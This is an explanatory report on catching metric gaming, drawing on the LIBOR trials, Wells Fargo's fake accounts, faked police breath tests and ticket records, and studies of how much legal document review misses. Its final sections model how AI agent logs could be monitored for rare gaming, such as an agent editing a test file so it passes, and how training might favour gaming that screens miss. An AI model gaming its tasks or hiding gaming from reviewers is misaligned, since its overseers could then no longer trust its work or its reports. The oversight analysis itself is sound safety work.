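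Hayes made a similar argument in London. He admitted asking submitters to choose a rate that suited his trades from the range the bank might plausibly pay, but denied asking anyone to submit a rate they did not believe in. The judge at his 2015 trial told the jury that, as a matter of law, a submission that took any account of trading advantage could not be genuine. The jury convicted Hayes on all eight counts, and he was sentenced to 14 years, reduced to 11 on appeal. He served five and a half, according to the Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Supreme Court quashes City traders' fraud convictions*. The commission, which can send possible miscarriages of justice back to the courts, reopened his case after the US ruling.

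In July 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously quashed his conviction and that of Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader found guilty over EURIBOR. Leggatt, writing for the court, held that a submission's honesty depended on whether the submitter really held the stated opinion, which was a question of fact for the jury. Jurors could infer from a trader's request that the submitter did not believe the rate, but a judge could not instruct them to do so.

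This conclusion is narrower than the American one. The US court found too little evidence that the submissions were false, whereas Leggatt wrote that there was ample evidence on which a properly directed jury could have convicted both men. He quashed the convictions because the juries had been misdirected.

Some of UBS's messages bear more directly on what the writer believed than Connolly's does. In March 2007 the manager of the yen submissions told a trader that 0.69% would probably be the bank's "unbiased contribution" to the three-month rate. The manager refused to go seven basis points "away from the truth", but UBS then submitted 0.67%, two basis points below his unbiased figure. The exchange is strong evidence that the trader's request changed the submission, but a defendant could argue that the bank might also have borrowed at 0.67%. There is less room for argument about a broker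 who told a UBS trader in January 2009 that he had been offering cheap three-month loans all morning, and that one of the offers "wasn't even true".

The FSA fined UBS for failing to observe proper standards of market conduct, on the view that LIBOR's definition did not allow a bank to consider its trading interests. UBS settled, and the FSA did not have to establish what any submitter believed. The same kind of message could therefore support a large fine without being enough for a safe conviction. In 2012, Parliament created a specific offence of making misleading statements about benchmarks, which also requires a false or misleading statement made by someone who knows this or is reckless about it.

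The Serious Fraud Office has said it will not seek a retrial of Hayes or Palombo, the law firm HSF Kramer reports, so no jury will decide, under the Supreme Court's test, whether Hayes conspired to have submitters put forward rates they did not believe. Several other former traders plan to challenge their convictions, and Mishcon de Reya's *Criminal proceedings/matters concluded* (2025) puts the number that may be unsafe at five.

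## Can transaction records expose gaming when nobody wrote about it?

The LIBOR chats mattered because a bank's submission looked the same whether or not a trader had asked for it. Other kinds of gaming leave marks in the routine data. A bank employee can open an account that a customer never wanted, or a police officer can breathe into a testing device to raise the day's total of breath tests, without discussing it with anyone. But the bank's computers and the device log what happened, and investigators can search those logs for entries that honest work would rarely produce. They did so at the American bank Wells Fargo, the police force in the Australian state of Victoria and the Connecticut State Police. In each case the public learned how many entries looked suspicious before anyone had established how many were false.

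### Wells Fargo's briefly funded accounts

Wells Fargo judged its branch staff by how many products, such as current accounts and credit cards, they sold each day. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the bank's independent directors, describes targets known as "50/50 plans" because managers expected only half the regions to meet them. Some employees met their targets by opening accounts without customers' consent.

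An unwanted account normally stays empty, so from 2002 the bank tracked its funding rate, the share of new accounts into which customers had put money. Some staff gamed this check too, through "simulated funding": they moved money from a customer's existing account into the new one for long enough to earn credit for the sale. Others deposited their own money and then withdrew it. Either way, the bank's data would show money entering a new account and soon leaving it.

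In 2015, after the Los Angeles City Attorney sued Wells Fargo, the bank hired the accounting firm PwC to look for accounts opened without customers' permission. PwC examined 93.5 million accounts opened between May 2011 and mid-2015, according to the trade magazine ABF Journal. The *Consent Order* (2016), the bank's settlement with the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, reports that PwC found 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit card accounts that "may not have been authorized", together about 2% of those examined.

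A second count in 2017 covered more than 165 million accounts opened between January 2009 and September 2016 and flagged 3.5 million as suspect. Wells Fargo attributed 981,000 of these to the added years. The rest of the increase came from a change in the method for identifying suspect accounts, which raised the count for the original period from 2.1 million to 2.55 million, according to Fox Business' *Wells Fargo's Sales-Scandal Tally Grows to Around 3.5 Million Accounts*.

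A customer who opened a savings account, moved some money in and then changed her mind would leave much the same trace as simulated funding, and nobody could tell from the transactions whether she had agreed to the account. The regulator's findings were more cautious than PwC's totals. The CFPB found that employees had, without authorisation, opened "hundreds of thousands" of deposit accounts and applied for "tens of thousands" of credit cards. Taken literally, the credit card figure would mean that most of the flagged applications were genuine. Wells Fargo settled without admitting or denying the findings.

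The flagged accounts still helped show where to look. FTI Consulting, a data analysis firm working for the directors' investigation, found that California had the most flagged accounts, followed by Arizona, and that through 2013 both had far more per employee than other states. Witnesses had separately named managers in both states as the source of extreme sales pressure. Even a list with many false alarms can point to the right places if the false alarms are spread fairly evenly.

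### Victoria's breath tests

Police in Victoria test drivers' breath for alcohol with a handheld device. It logs the date, time and result of each test but not who was tested, so an officer can record a fake test by blowing into the device or covering its air inlet.

In September 2017 an anonymous letter reached the Transport Accident Commission, a state body that paid for some of the force's road-safety work. The writer, who claimed to be a serving officer, said that colleagues had been faking tests for more than ten years, and that some of them tore open unused breathing straws and threw them away in view of the station's cameras.

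*Investigation into the falsification of Preliminary Breath Tests within Victoria Police* (Comrie, 2018) describes how the force checked the claim, beginning with 50 devices and one holiday weekend. One highway patrol unit had apparently tested 26 drivers in 12 minutes, including two with traces of alcohol, whose licences the officers should have stopped to check. The force also appeared to have used about 900,000 fewer straws than it needed over two years, which seemed to support the allegation. That shortfall disappeared when analysts counted purchases instead of relying on patchy records of which units had received straws. The force had bought 19.6 million straws for 17.7 million tests.

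The analysts then wrote a rule that flagged any run of ten or more tests with 30 seconds or less between them. They applied it to all 17,726,244 tests logged from July 2012 to December 2017, and it flagged 258,509, or about 1.5%. They warned that nobody had validated the rule in the field. The force nevertheless announced on 30 May 2018 that officers had falsified 258,463 tests. SBS's *Victoria Police stripped of $4m in funding after breath test scandal* reported that about $4 million of the force's funding was put on hold.

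The force brought back a former head, Neil Comrie, to lead the investigation, and his team timed officers at the roadside. Across 532 honest tests, the average gap was about 26 seconds, and in one run 31 tests in a row came in under 30 seconds. The rule would have flagged these officers as cheats, and Comrie concluded that the true number of false tests was probably lower than the force had announced, perhaps much lower. The rule could also miss false tests, since an officer who mixed three of them in with real ones would never produce a run of ten. Comrie thought that nobody could establish the true figure.

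Checking the suspicious runs one by one was slow. Comrie's team examined 18 drink-driving operations that the Commission had funded in 2016–17, covering more than 42,000 tests, and found runs worth investigating in 12 of them. After comparing the logs with duty reports and patrol car data, they still strongly suspected only two runs, totalling 28 tests. They had judged the runs against the fastest honest testing they had seen, a generous standard because Comrie doubted that many crews could sustain that pace. In Ireland, where police breath-test records had a discrepancy of up to 1.458 million tests, consultants estimated that a full audit would take 21 years.

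### Connecticut's unmatched tickets

Police officers in Connecticut submit records of traffic stops to a database that the state uses to check for racial profiling. The courts keep their own records of the tickets they handle. In 2022 the newspaper group Hearst Connecticut Media reported that four state troopers had invented hundreds of tickets to look more productive. Analysts at the University of Connecticut then compared the two sets of records. Connecticut Public (2023) quotes them as having "a high level of confidence" that troopers had falsified at least 25,966 records, and they thought the number could be higher.

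"Falsified" implies intent, which a mismatch between two databases cannot establish. A trooper who mistyped an identification number, or cancelled a ticket after logging the stop, could produce a mismatch by accident. The audit also found the reverse problem, with at least 2.5% of records missing from the profiling data, according to the ACLU of Connecticut (2023), a civil liberties group. Padding cannot explain those gaps, because someone trying to look busy has no reason to leave out real stops. Carelessness might explain them, although the missing stops disproportionately involved drivers of colour.

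The errors distorted the data on race, whatever the troopers intended. The extra records disproportionately described white drivers, and together the errors made troopers appear to ticket more white drivers and fewer minority drivers than they really did (Wilton Bulletin, 2023). A fake ticket entered to make one trooper look more productive could therefore also distort a measure of racial bias.

In July 2023, Governor Ned Lamont ordered a separate inquiry to go beyond the mismatch (Connecticut governor's office, *Governor Lamont Commissions Independent Review of Falsified Reporting of Traffic Records*, 2023). Its report came out on 31 January 2024, but the dispute continued. In *New Report on False State Police Ticket Records Raises Questions and Concerns* (2024), the ACLU of Connecticut wrote that reading the new report more carefully reinforced its concerns. Even for the four troopers in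 the original newspaper story, discipline followed individual internal investigations. The force suspended one for ten days and another for two days, and the remaining two retired before the investigations ended.

### Who asked, and how long the data had waited

People inside Wells Fargo had seen signs of gaming for years. The funding rate fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, and the true rate was presumably lower because faked deposits counted as real. In a 2004 memo, an internal investigator reported that sales-gaming cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. Senior managers accepted some low-quality accounts as the price of growth and blamed the cheating on individual employees.

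In 2013, the Los Angeles Times reported on the practices in Los Angeles branches. The chief executive, John Stumpf, asked how many people the bank was firing for this, and learned it was about 1% of the branch division's staff a year. He and other executives took this as evidence that nearly everyone was honest. The figure counted only employees the bank had caught, and at 1% a year the total would keep growing. The OCC (2016), the federal regulator of national banks, also criticised the bank's auditors for never examining sales practices company-wide.

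The funding rate was the bank's main measure of quality, but it could improve in a region with an unusual amount of fraud, misleading even someone who watched it closely. After 2009 the rate in Los Angeles was consistently better than the average for the whole branch network, although the city was becoming the centre of simulated funding. FTI Consulting tested whether faked deposits explained the better rate by removing the flagged accounts from the calculation, but the pattern remained.

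Victoria's records had received far less attention. The force began logging breath tests electronically around 2000 and promised in its 2000–01 annual report that the data would help it assess its operations. Technicians downloaded the logs every three months when they recalibrated the devices, but the data was, in Comrie's words, "simply retained". Analysts in the road-policing command told his team that they did not try to get it, because it was unavailable or incomplete.

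The force had already investigated suspected false tests in 1996, 1999, 2004 and 2014, but had treated them largely as isolated incidents. In the 2014 case, a supervisor checking duty reports caught two officers who had covered the inlet of a device to produce 42 false tests on one occasion and 40 on another. A 2004 audit suggested that officers at one station were overstating their tests by 51%, but investigators found that the data was corrupt.

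By the time of Comrie's investigation, some of the evidence was too old to use. The force held about 41 million records from devices it had since retired. The logs did not record whether a test came from a patrol car or a roadside checkpoint, and the team could no longer time the old devices in use, so it could not work out how quickly officers might have completed a run of genuine tests.

Connecticut's discrepancies went back to 2014, nine years before the audit. The governor's office noted that they had declined every year but that some troopers still had significant numbers of them in 2021. Both sets of records existed throughout that period, but it took a newspaper story about four troopers to prompt the comparison.

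### What the records left out

The transaction records did not show why anyone had cheated, and sometimes they did not show who had. Victoria's logs identified the device but not the officer using it. Units passed devices around, and some tracked them in loose-leaf folders, whose pages could go missing. The devices could have recorded the location of each test, but the force had that feature switched off when it bought them, partly because waiting for a satellite signal slowed testing.

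Comrie therefore relied on admissions. State prosecutors had advised that faking a test was not a crime, and the chief commissioner told officers that the investigation was not a witch-hunt. More than 350 officers then joined group discussions run by an outside ethics specialist. They said experienced officers taught the practice to new recruits, and they blamed targets they considered meaningless and impossible to meet. In April 2017 the force had set a goal of 4.5 million tests a year, based simply on the number of licensed drivers in the state. It recorded 3.2 million tests in 2016–17.

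The anonymous letter had alleged a different motive. It claimed that the force used false tests to win more money from the Commission and that senior officers knew. Comrie found no evidence that anyone had gained personally or that commanders had known, though the finding about commanders rests largely on asking them. Awkwardly, the force also published its disputed test totals without qualification in its annual report, months after announcing the scandal.

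At Wells Fargo, the evidence of motive came from interviews and emails. Staff who had cheated blamed pressure from managers more often than bonuses, which is plausible given how small the bonuses were. In early 2012, a banker who made about 13 qualifying sales a day could earn a bonus of $800 for the quarter, and one who made about nine could earn $250. Many employees feared losing their jobs if they missed their targets. One Arizona manager wrote that district managers had taught branches to sell customers several accounts on the same day on the basis of "false customer needs". Customers may have agreed to some of those sales, so a search for unauthorised accounts could miss accounts that served no purpose.

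Police in Victoria also gamed breath tests in a way that no timing rule could detect. The state budget set a target for 99.5% of tests to show that the driver was within the legal limit, so catching too many drunk drivers counted as missing the target. Comrie found that police systematically ran their testing to process as many drivers as possible while avoiding those likely to fail. The tests were real and correctly logged, and investigators learned the reason for them from the officers.

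## How do investigators find a few messages among millions, and how many do they miss?

A simple rule can flag ten breath tests logged in under five minutes, but no such rule can find the email in which a sergeant explains why the tests were fake, because people write messages in their own words. A large company may hold millions of these messages. Lawyers have searched such collections for decades, and several researchers have measured how much those searches miss.

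### Document review in a lawsuit

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other in a stage called discovery. One side might, for example, ask for everything the other holds about the shredding of records. The lawyers who answer must certify that they made a reasonable inquiry. A court treats an incomplete answer as a failure to answer, but it can also limit a search that would cost more than it is likely to be worth.

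The company first collects the emails and files of staff who might hold something relevant. Its lawyers then narrow the collection with keyword searches or other software. Reviewers, often lawyers on short contracts, read what remains, mark each document as relevant or not, and hold back confidential exchanges between the company and its lawyers. They may then read a random sample of the documents the search left out to estimate how many relevant ones it missed.

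Document review accounts for 50 to 90% of what companies spend on discovery, according to Bloomberg Law's trade article *Under Fire*. Very little of what they hand over proves important. *Humans Against the Machines* (Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues, 2020) cites survey data from 2008 on major cases that went to trial. On average, companies produced almost 5 million pages per case, and lawyers marked 4,772 of them as exhibits, about one in a thousand.

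Suppose a company collects a million emails and its search returns 50,000. Reviewers read these and mark 40,000 as relevant, so the search has a precision of 80%. They then draw 2,000 emails at random from the 950,000 the search discarded and find 20 relevant ones, or 1%. If that rate holds for all the discarded emails, the search missed about 9,500 relevant ones. It therefore found 40,000 of about 49,500 relevant emails, a recall of about 81%.

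That estimate depends on only 20 emails, and another random sample of 2,000 might easily have contained 14 or 28. With the usual 95% margin of error, the pile could hold between about 5,800 and 14,600 relevant emails, which puts recall between 73% and 87%. Reviewers learn much less from sampling when relevant messages are rare. If the pile held only 20, a sample of 2,000 would contain none of them about 96% of the time, and the reviewers could not tell whether the search had missed 20 emails or a few hundred.

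Keeling and colleagues describe a recall of 75 to 80% as typically appropriate for answering a discovery request, so a search that meets this standard may miss one relevant document in four. Those omissions may do little harm when hundreds of other documents show the same thing, but they are more serious when a single email is the only proof of what someone intended.

### The lawyers who thought they had 75%

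Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested keyword searching on just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, held for the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. IBM's search software, STAIRS, could find any word or combination of words in them.

The two main defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned these into searches. The lawyers read the results and could ask for as many further searches as they liked. They had said at the start that they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents to defend the case, and searching for each request ended only when a lawyer stated in writing that they were satisfied.

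Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so a manageable random sample of everything the searches had not retrieved would have contained too few relevant ones to count reliably. They instead sampled the groups of unretrieved documents where they expected to find relevant ones, and the lawyers judged these samples without knowing where they came from. Across the 40 requests that Blair and Maron measured, recall averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. Any relevant documents in the groups they did not sample would lower these figures, so 20% is a maximum.

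Average precision, the share of returned documents that were relevant, was 79%, which may help explain the lawyers' confidence. They saw only what the searches returned, not the relevant documents still in the files. Blair and Maron checked whether the lawyers were more easily satisfied by searches with high precision, but the difference was too small to be conclusive.

The searches failed mainly because the lawyers and paralegals could not predict how other people would describe things. For one request about an accident, the paralegals searched for that word and some relevant names. Other documents used "event", "problem" or "the subject of your last letter" instead. The minutes of one meeting began with the remark that everyone knew why they were there. People who criticised what had happened tended to call it an accident, while those who might have been to blame preferred phrases such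 as "unfortunate situation". Investigators looking for metric gaming face the same difficulty, because people with a lot to hide have a strong reason to describe it vaguely.

Other documents used names that no outsider would guess. Blair and Maron followed one technical subject, "trap correction", through the files and found that some writers called it the "wire warp" and others the "shunt correction system". Its inventor called it the "Roman circle method", and people who had tested it in another city called it the "air truck". Blair and Maron spent more than 40 hours on this search and stopped only because they ran out of time. Someone searching Enron's emails for "congestion" would also have missed a message that mentioned only "Death Star".

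The size of the collection made matters worse, because some single words brought up more than 10,000 documents and searchers added more words to cut the number down. Blair and Maron use invented figures to show how quickly this reduces recall. If there is a 60% chance that the searcher thinks of a certain word, and 70% of the relevant documents contain it, the chance of finding any given relevant document is 42%. For a second word, chances of 50% and 60% give 30%. A search that requires both words finds a relevant document only 12.6% of the time, if the four chances are independent. If a search requires five words and each of the chances is 70%, the figure falls below 3%.

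Salton (1986), another specialist in text searching, objected that the paralegals could have found more by using broader searches and accepting more irrelevant results. Blair and Maron had anticipated part of this objection, agreeing that some combination of words would find almost any set of documents. But they compared the searcher to someone who buys a combination lock and has to work out the combination alone. The auditors who searched the British regulator's files for "IBOR" did roughly what Salton recommended, but they would still have missed a note that discussed the rate without naming it.

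### Learning from reviewers' decisions

Lawyers can read a set of documents, label each as relevant or irrelevant, and have software find the words and combinations of words that distinguish the two groups. This method, usually called predictive coding, means lawyers don't have to guess which words to search for. The software uses what it finds to score every unread document. Lawyers can then read and label the documents with the highest scores, and the software recalculates the scores using the new labels.

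This helps with the vocabulary problem because relevant documents tend to share more than one word. If the known reports of an accident also mention a particular girder and site, the software may give a high score to a memo about an "unfortunate situation" involving that girder. The lawyers then choose a cut-off score. A lower cut-off finds more of the relevant documents but usually more irrelevant ones too.

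The best-known evidence for such methods comes from the Enron emails. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, used results from a 2009 exercise at the Text Retrieval Conference, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs. Eleven teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments for documents that answered one or more of seven invented requests. Grossman and Cormack studied the five requests handled by two of the teams, the San Francisco search firm H5 and Cormack's own team at the University of Waterloo.

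Cormack's team began with ordinary searches, then read and judged about 12,500 documents across its four requests, at around 22 seconds each. It used these judgments to train a program originally developed to filter spam. People then read about 50,000 more documents in order of the program's scores, at about three seconds each. The work took about 30 hours per request, while reading the entire collection at 22 seconds a document would have taken about 5,100 hours. H5 instead wrote many narrow queries and refined them as it checked the results against 20,000 documents that its staff had read.

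For the manual review in their comparison, Grossman and Cormack used the reviewers who had helped to mark the exercise. Law students read the samples for some requests, and lawyers working for document-review companies read them for others. Grossman and Cormack used these samples to estimate how well the reviewers would have done on the whole collection. The exercise treated a senior lawyer's rulings on disputed documents as correct.

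| Subject of the request | Recall, assisted | Recall, manual | Precision, assisted | Precision, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| Fantasy football and gambling | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
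| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The teams using software read 1.9% of the collection on average. Their advantage in precision over manual review was far too large to be chance, but the difference in average recall was not statistically significant. Manual review did about as well as the software when the topic was fantasy football, perhaps because reviewers could easily recognise it.

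### Why reviewers miss what is in front of them

Grossman and Cormack looked at 211 documents on shredding and football that the professional reviewers had wrongly marked as irrelevant. They attributed 65% of the mistakes to plain error, such as inattention, including one email whose writer expected to be "shredding" until 11am. They attributed another 31% to a misreading of the instructions and thought that only 4% were debatable. This was their own classification, and some information scientists dispute the general conclusion. According to e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012), a post on a lawyer's blog, they think that judgements of relevance are inherently fuzzy and that carelessness explains only part of the disagreement between reviewers.

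Reviewers often disagree about which documents are relevant. Two professional teams read the same 5,000 documents from a merger investigation, and Grossman and Cormack calculated that both teams had marked only 28% of the documents that at least one had marked as relevant. Any recall figure therefore depends on who judges relevance. In Blair and Maron's experiment, however, the two lawyers' decisions were almost perfectly consistent when they were given some of the same documents again without being told. A lawyer who knows the case and is judging documents for her own use may be much more consistent than a team of outsiders working from written instructions.

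### Whether the comparison was fair

Keeling and colleagues, who include a partner at a large law firm, a lawyer at AT&T and two consultants, set out the main criticisms of the Enron comparison. They use predictive coding in almost all their cases, but they complain that courts and software companies have read too much into the results.

One criticism is that Grossman and Cormack chose two of the best teams. They had said openly that they picked the two most likely to show that software could improve on manual review. Keeling and colleagues point out that the average recall of all 24 sets of results submitted by the 11 teams was 41.4%, lower than the manual reviewers' 59.3%. The two averages cover different requests, so they are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the choice of team matters a great deal.

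People on Cormack's team read every document the team submitted, which would have removed many of the software's mistakes. The experiment compared people guided by software with people reading unaided, so it cannot show how precise the software would have been alone.

The way the exercise settled the correct answers was also a problem. Only the teams could appeal against a reviewer's decision, and they won 89.7% of their appeals on average. The reviewers had no chance to argue back, and the senior lawyer knew which side each ruling would favour. One of the two chosen teams appealed against 97.5% of the decisions it disagreed with. The organisers had also sampled very few of the documents that no team had selected, so each sampled document stood for many more. William Webber, an information scientist whose analysis Keeling and colleagues cite, found that a successful appeal over one of these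 documents could count 150 times as much as another. Without this weighting, the law students' precision on the first request in the table rose from 5% to 41%. The unweighted figure is not a fair estimate either, because the sample contained a far higher proportion of relevant documents than the whole collection.

Keeling and colleagues also doubt that volunteer law students can stand in for experienced lawyers. The recall figures in the table give this doubt little support. The students handled the first two requests and found more than 75% of the relevant documents each time. The two lowest figures, 25.2% and 36.9%, came from the professional firms. Those firms were also volunteering, however, and may have taken less care than they would for a paying client.

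Some flaws in the comparison favoured the manual reviewers. They had more detailed instructions than the teams. Their samples also had a higher share of relevant documents than the full collection, where boredom might have made them miss more.

The evidence that software reduces reading is much stronger than the evidence that it finds more than careful people would. Two skilled teams using software reached a recall of roughly 77% while reading about a fiftieth of the documents, and that reduction would remain even after a generous correction in the reviewers' favor.

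In 2012 a federal court in New York became the first to approve predictive coding, in a sex-discrimination case against the advertising group Publicis. The judge relied heavily on Grossman and Cormack's article. The company had about 3 million emails to search and wanted to read only the 40,000 with the highest scores. The judge declined to approve that limit in advance because nobody yet knew how many relevant emails it would leave out.

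### What a second reading does

Keeling and colleagues ran an experiment on a real case with more than 10 million documents. They trained a model on 9,359 examples and set its cut-off to reach 75% recall, which gave 80.69% precision. Lawyers then read the selected documents and removed those they thought irrelevant. Keeling and colleagues reported that this review raised precision to 96.4% and lowered recall by less than three percentage points.

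Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review*, replied that the figures were wrong. Experts had checked a sample of 1,602 documents selected by the model. If precision was 80.69%, about 1,293 of these were relevant. The reviewers rejected 218 documents, but the experts found that 57 of those were relevant. That left 1,384 accepted documents, of which 1,236 were relevant, which raised precision to 89.3%. Recall fell from 75% to 71.7% because the reviewers had rejected 57 of the 1,293 relevant documents.

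The 96.4% matches the share of the sample that reviewers did not wrongly reject, which leaves out the 148 irrelevant documents they let through. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2024) deny making a material error in *Humans Against the Machines*, a reply with the same main title as their first article. But the correction looks right based on the published numbers.

In both sets of figures, a second reading removes some false hits but also loses some true ones. It cannot recover any message the software discarded.

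### What the searcher has to know first

Every search described here began with a question. Blair and Maron's lawyers knew there had been an accident. The teams searching Enron's emails had a written request and could question the senior lawyer for up to ten hours about what it covered. Document review therefore suits an investigator who already suspects something or is looking for more cases of a known kind, as FERC was once it had the Enron lawyers' memo.

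Predictive coding needs examples as well. Keeling and colleagues used 9,359 documents for training, of which 2,341 were relevant, whereas an investigator may have only a single suspicious chat message. The examples also affect which messages the software finds. If UBS's lawyers had trained a model in 2008 on emails about lowballing, it would have learned the vocabulary of banks that worried about looking weak, and it might well have given a low score to a trader's request for a high three-month rate.

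A document's score also doesn't reliably show how important it is. Keeling and colleagues looked up the scores of 1,015 documents from their case that lawyers had used as exhibits. On a scale of 0 to 100, 590 scored 90 or more, but the other 425 scored lower, one of them only 1.31. Keeling and colleagues conclude that predictive coding cannot reliably find key documents. That is a little harsh, since more than half of the exhibits were among the very few documents in the collection that scored that high. But the model had learned what relevant documents usually look like, and the most revealing message in a case may look quite different.

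All of these experiments used software older than today's large language models, which can compare a document with a written description of what to look for and may need few or no examples. People still have to write that description, and they can learn what the model missed only by reading some of the documents it rejected.

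## How much of a log has to be read to catch rare gaming?

Sampling the documents a search rejected works poorly when few of them are relevant, and the most serious gaming may be very rare. The work needed to catch it can be estimated for a hypothetical company whose AI agents produce 1,000,000 logs a day, 20 of which contain gaming. One person can judge six logs an hour.

Ten minutes is an optimistic estimate of the time needed to read a log. A person would need more than 100 hours to read a transcript of 2.5 million tokens, the maximum in the security exercise that Dubois and colleagues ran. Even at ten minutes each, reading every log would take about 167,000 hours a day, which would require nearly 21,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

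### Reading at random

If the company reads a random share *f* of each day's logs, it skips any one gaming log with probability 1 − *f* and all 20 with probability (1 − *f*)²⁰. The chance that it reads at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)²⁰. If it reads 1% of the logs, that chance is about 18%.

To be 95% sure of reading at least one of the 20 cases, the company needs to read a fraction *f* of the logs such that (1 − *f*)²⁰ = 0.05, which makes *f* about 13.9%. That is 139,000 logs a day, which would take 23,000 hours to read. On average, the readers would come across fewer than three of the 20 cases. This is enough only if they recognise gaming every time they see it. If they recognised it four times out of five, they would need to read 174,000 logs a day to have the same 95% chance of catching a case.

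A more realistic team of 100 people could read 4,800 logs a day, which gives a 9% chance of reading at least one gaming log that day. If the gaming continued, the chance of having read one would reach 95% after 31 days. By then the agents would have produced about 620 gaming logs, and the team would have read about three of them. That may be good enough to catch gaming that a model repeats every day, but not a single incident that does serious harm.

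### Letting a program read first

The company could instead have a program screen every log and pass the suspicious ones to people. Suppose the program flags 90% of the logs that contain gaming and 1% of those that don't. These rates are assumed, not measured on any real AI reviewer.

The screen flags 18 of the 20 gaming logs and 1% of the 999,980 innocent ones, or about 10,000. Reading all the flagged logs takes 1,670 hours a day, the work of about 209 full-time readers. Reading the random sample takes 14 times as long and finds three cases instead of 18.

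Only one flagged log in 557 is a real case. A reviewer judging 48 logs a day would see a real case about once every 12 working days, and might well stop expecting one. Lawyers reviewing Enron's emails overlooked plain references to shredding, even though relevant documents were far more common there.

With gaming this rare, review time depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate. Raising recall from 90% to 95% would catch one more case a day, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would save 1,500 hours. The company could also read a random sample of the flagged logs. Reading 1,540 of them would take 256 hours and give it a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

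Checking whether the screen's recall was actually 90% would be much harder. The two cases it missed are among 990,000 rejected logs, and the company would have to read about 769,000 of those to be 95% sure of finding even one. In practice, the company would have to plant known examples of gaming and count how many the screen caught. That would measure recall only for the kinds of gaming someone thought to plant, whereas people reading logs at random can notice kinds nobody had imagined.

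### What a second screen adds

Suppose the company runs a second, equally accurate screen on the flagged logs. If its mistakes are independent of the first screen's, it keeps 90% of the 18 real cases, or about 16, and 1% of the 10,000 innocent logs, or 100. Three people could read the remaining 116 logs, which takes 19 hours in total. The second screen misses about two more real cases.

The reduction in reading depends mostly on the two screens making independent errors, but screens applied to the same log may well make the same mistakes. Suppose the company asked an agent to repair a faulty test, and the agent edited the test file. Editing the test is also an obvious way to cheat, so both screens might flag the log. The table shows how much reading remains if the second screen repeats various shares of the first one's false alarms. It assumes that 16 real cases remain each time.

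| Share of false alarms repeated | Innocent logs left | Hours of reading a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 100 | 19 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 336 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 836 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1,669 |

The second screen has a 1% false alarm rate across all the logs in every row, so testing it separately would not reveal the problem. The company would have to test both screens on the same logs.

The company could also run both screens on every log and have people read whatever either one flags. A gaming log then escapes only if both screens miss it. If the screens' errors are independent, recall rises from 90% to 99%, but people have to read nearly twice as many logs. If both screens miss the same kind of gaming, recall stays at 90% and the extra logs people read are all false alarms.

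Two screening methods are more likely to make different mistakes if they use different information. In Victoria, investigators used duty reports and patrol car data to help narrow down the suspicious runs of breath tests. A second program using the same timestamps could not have done this.

### Making gaming a bad bet

Reviewing logs can also discourage gaming, even when reviewers find none. Suppose gaming a task earns someone $50, getting caught costs them $5,000, and readers always recognise gaming in the logs they review. If the company reviews a random share *r* of logs, the person can expect to lose *r* × $5,000 each time they game a task, which is more than the $50 gain once *r* is above 1%. In general, the break-even review rate is the gain divided by the penalty, and it doubles if readers recognise gaming only half the time.

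At our invented company, a 1% rate means reading 10,000 logs a day, which takes about as long as reading everything the first screen flagged. A penalty of $50,000 would cut the work to 1,000 logs and 167 hours, while a penalty of $250 would raise it to 200,000 logs and 33,000 hours.

The number of gaming logs does not appear in this calculation, so deterrence does not require more review as gaming becomes rarer. It is hard to tell whether deterrence is working, though. If there are 20 gaming logs a day and a company reviews 1% of its logs, it has more than a one-in-three chance of finding no cases in five days.

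This calculation applies only to people who know roughly how likely review is and believe a reviewer will act on what they find. At UBS, some of the managers who read the traders' requests were making such requests themselves, so the traders had little to fear from them. The problem at Wells Fargo was instead that staff who feared dismissal over missed sales targets could keep their jobs by cheating and would lose them if caught. Because the gain equaled the penalty, the break-even review rate was 100%.

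Reviewers are more likely to catch gaming that is repeated. If they read 1% of logs and someone games one log every working day for a year, there is a 92% chance that they read at least one of the gamed logs. The company can then check the person's other logs, if it has kept them.

An AI agent has no wages or job to lose, but developers can penalise it in training by lowering the score of any run in which they find gaming. The same ratio then applies to average scores, and the agent doesn't need to know the review rate, because training favours whatever behaviour has scored well.

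Developers could penalise every flagged run without anyone reading it. With the first screen above, they would penalise 90% of gamed runs and 1% of honest ones. Any penalty above about 1.12 times the gain from gaming would then make gaming score worse on average than honest work. But gaming that the screen misses would score best, so training could favour gaming that looks honest, as in Christiano's 2021 story.

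Once training ends, a penalty no longer changes what the agent does. Finding a single case may still be more useful than it is with people, because every copy of the agent runs on the same model. If the other 19 cases have the same cause, retraining or withdrawing the model may deal with them too, whereas firing one dishonest trader does nothing about 19 others. Finding at least one case is therefore a more sensible aim for AI agents than for a bank's staff, provided the agent cannot tell which runs people will read. Choosing the sample after the runs have finished helps to ensure that.

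### Cash reports that few people open

US law requires banks, casinos and some other businesses to report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) any cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), businesses filed about 167 million reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. In that time, law enforcement agencies opened about 9 million of them, or 5.4%, through FinCEN's portal. Some agencies also download reports into their own systems. Counting both routes, agencies opened less than 3% of the decade's reports during 2023.

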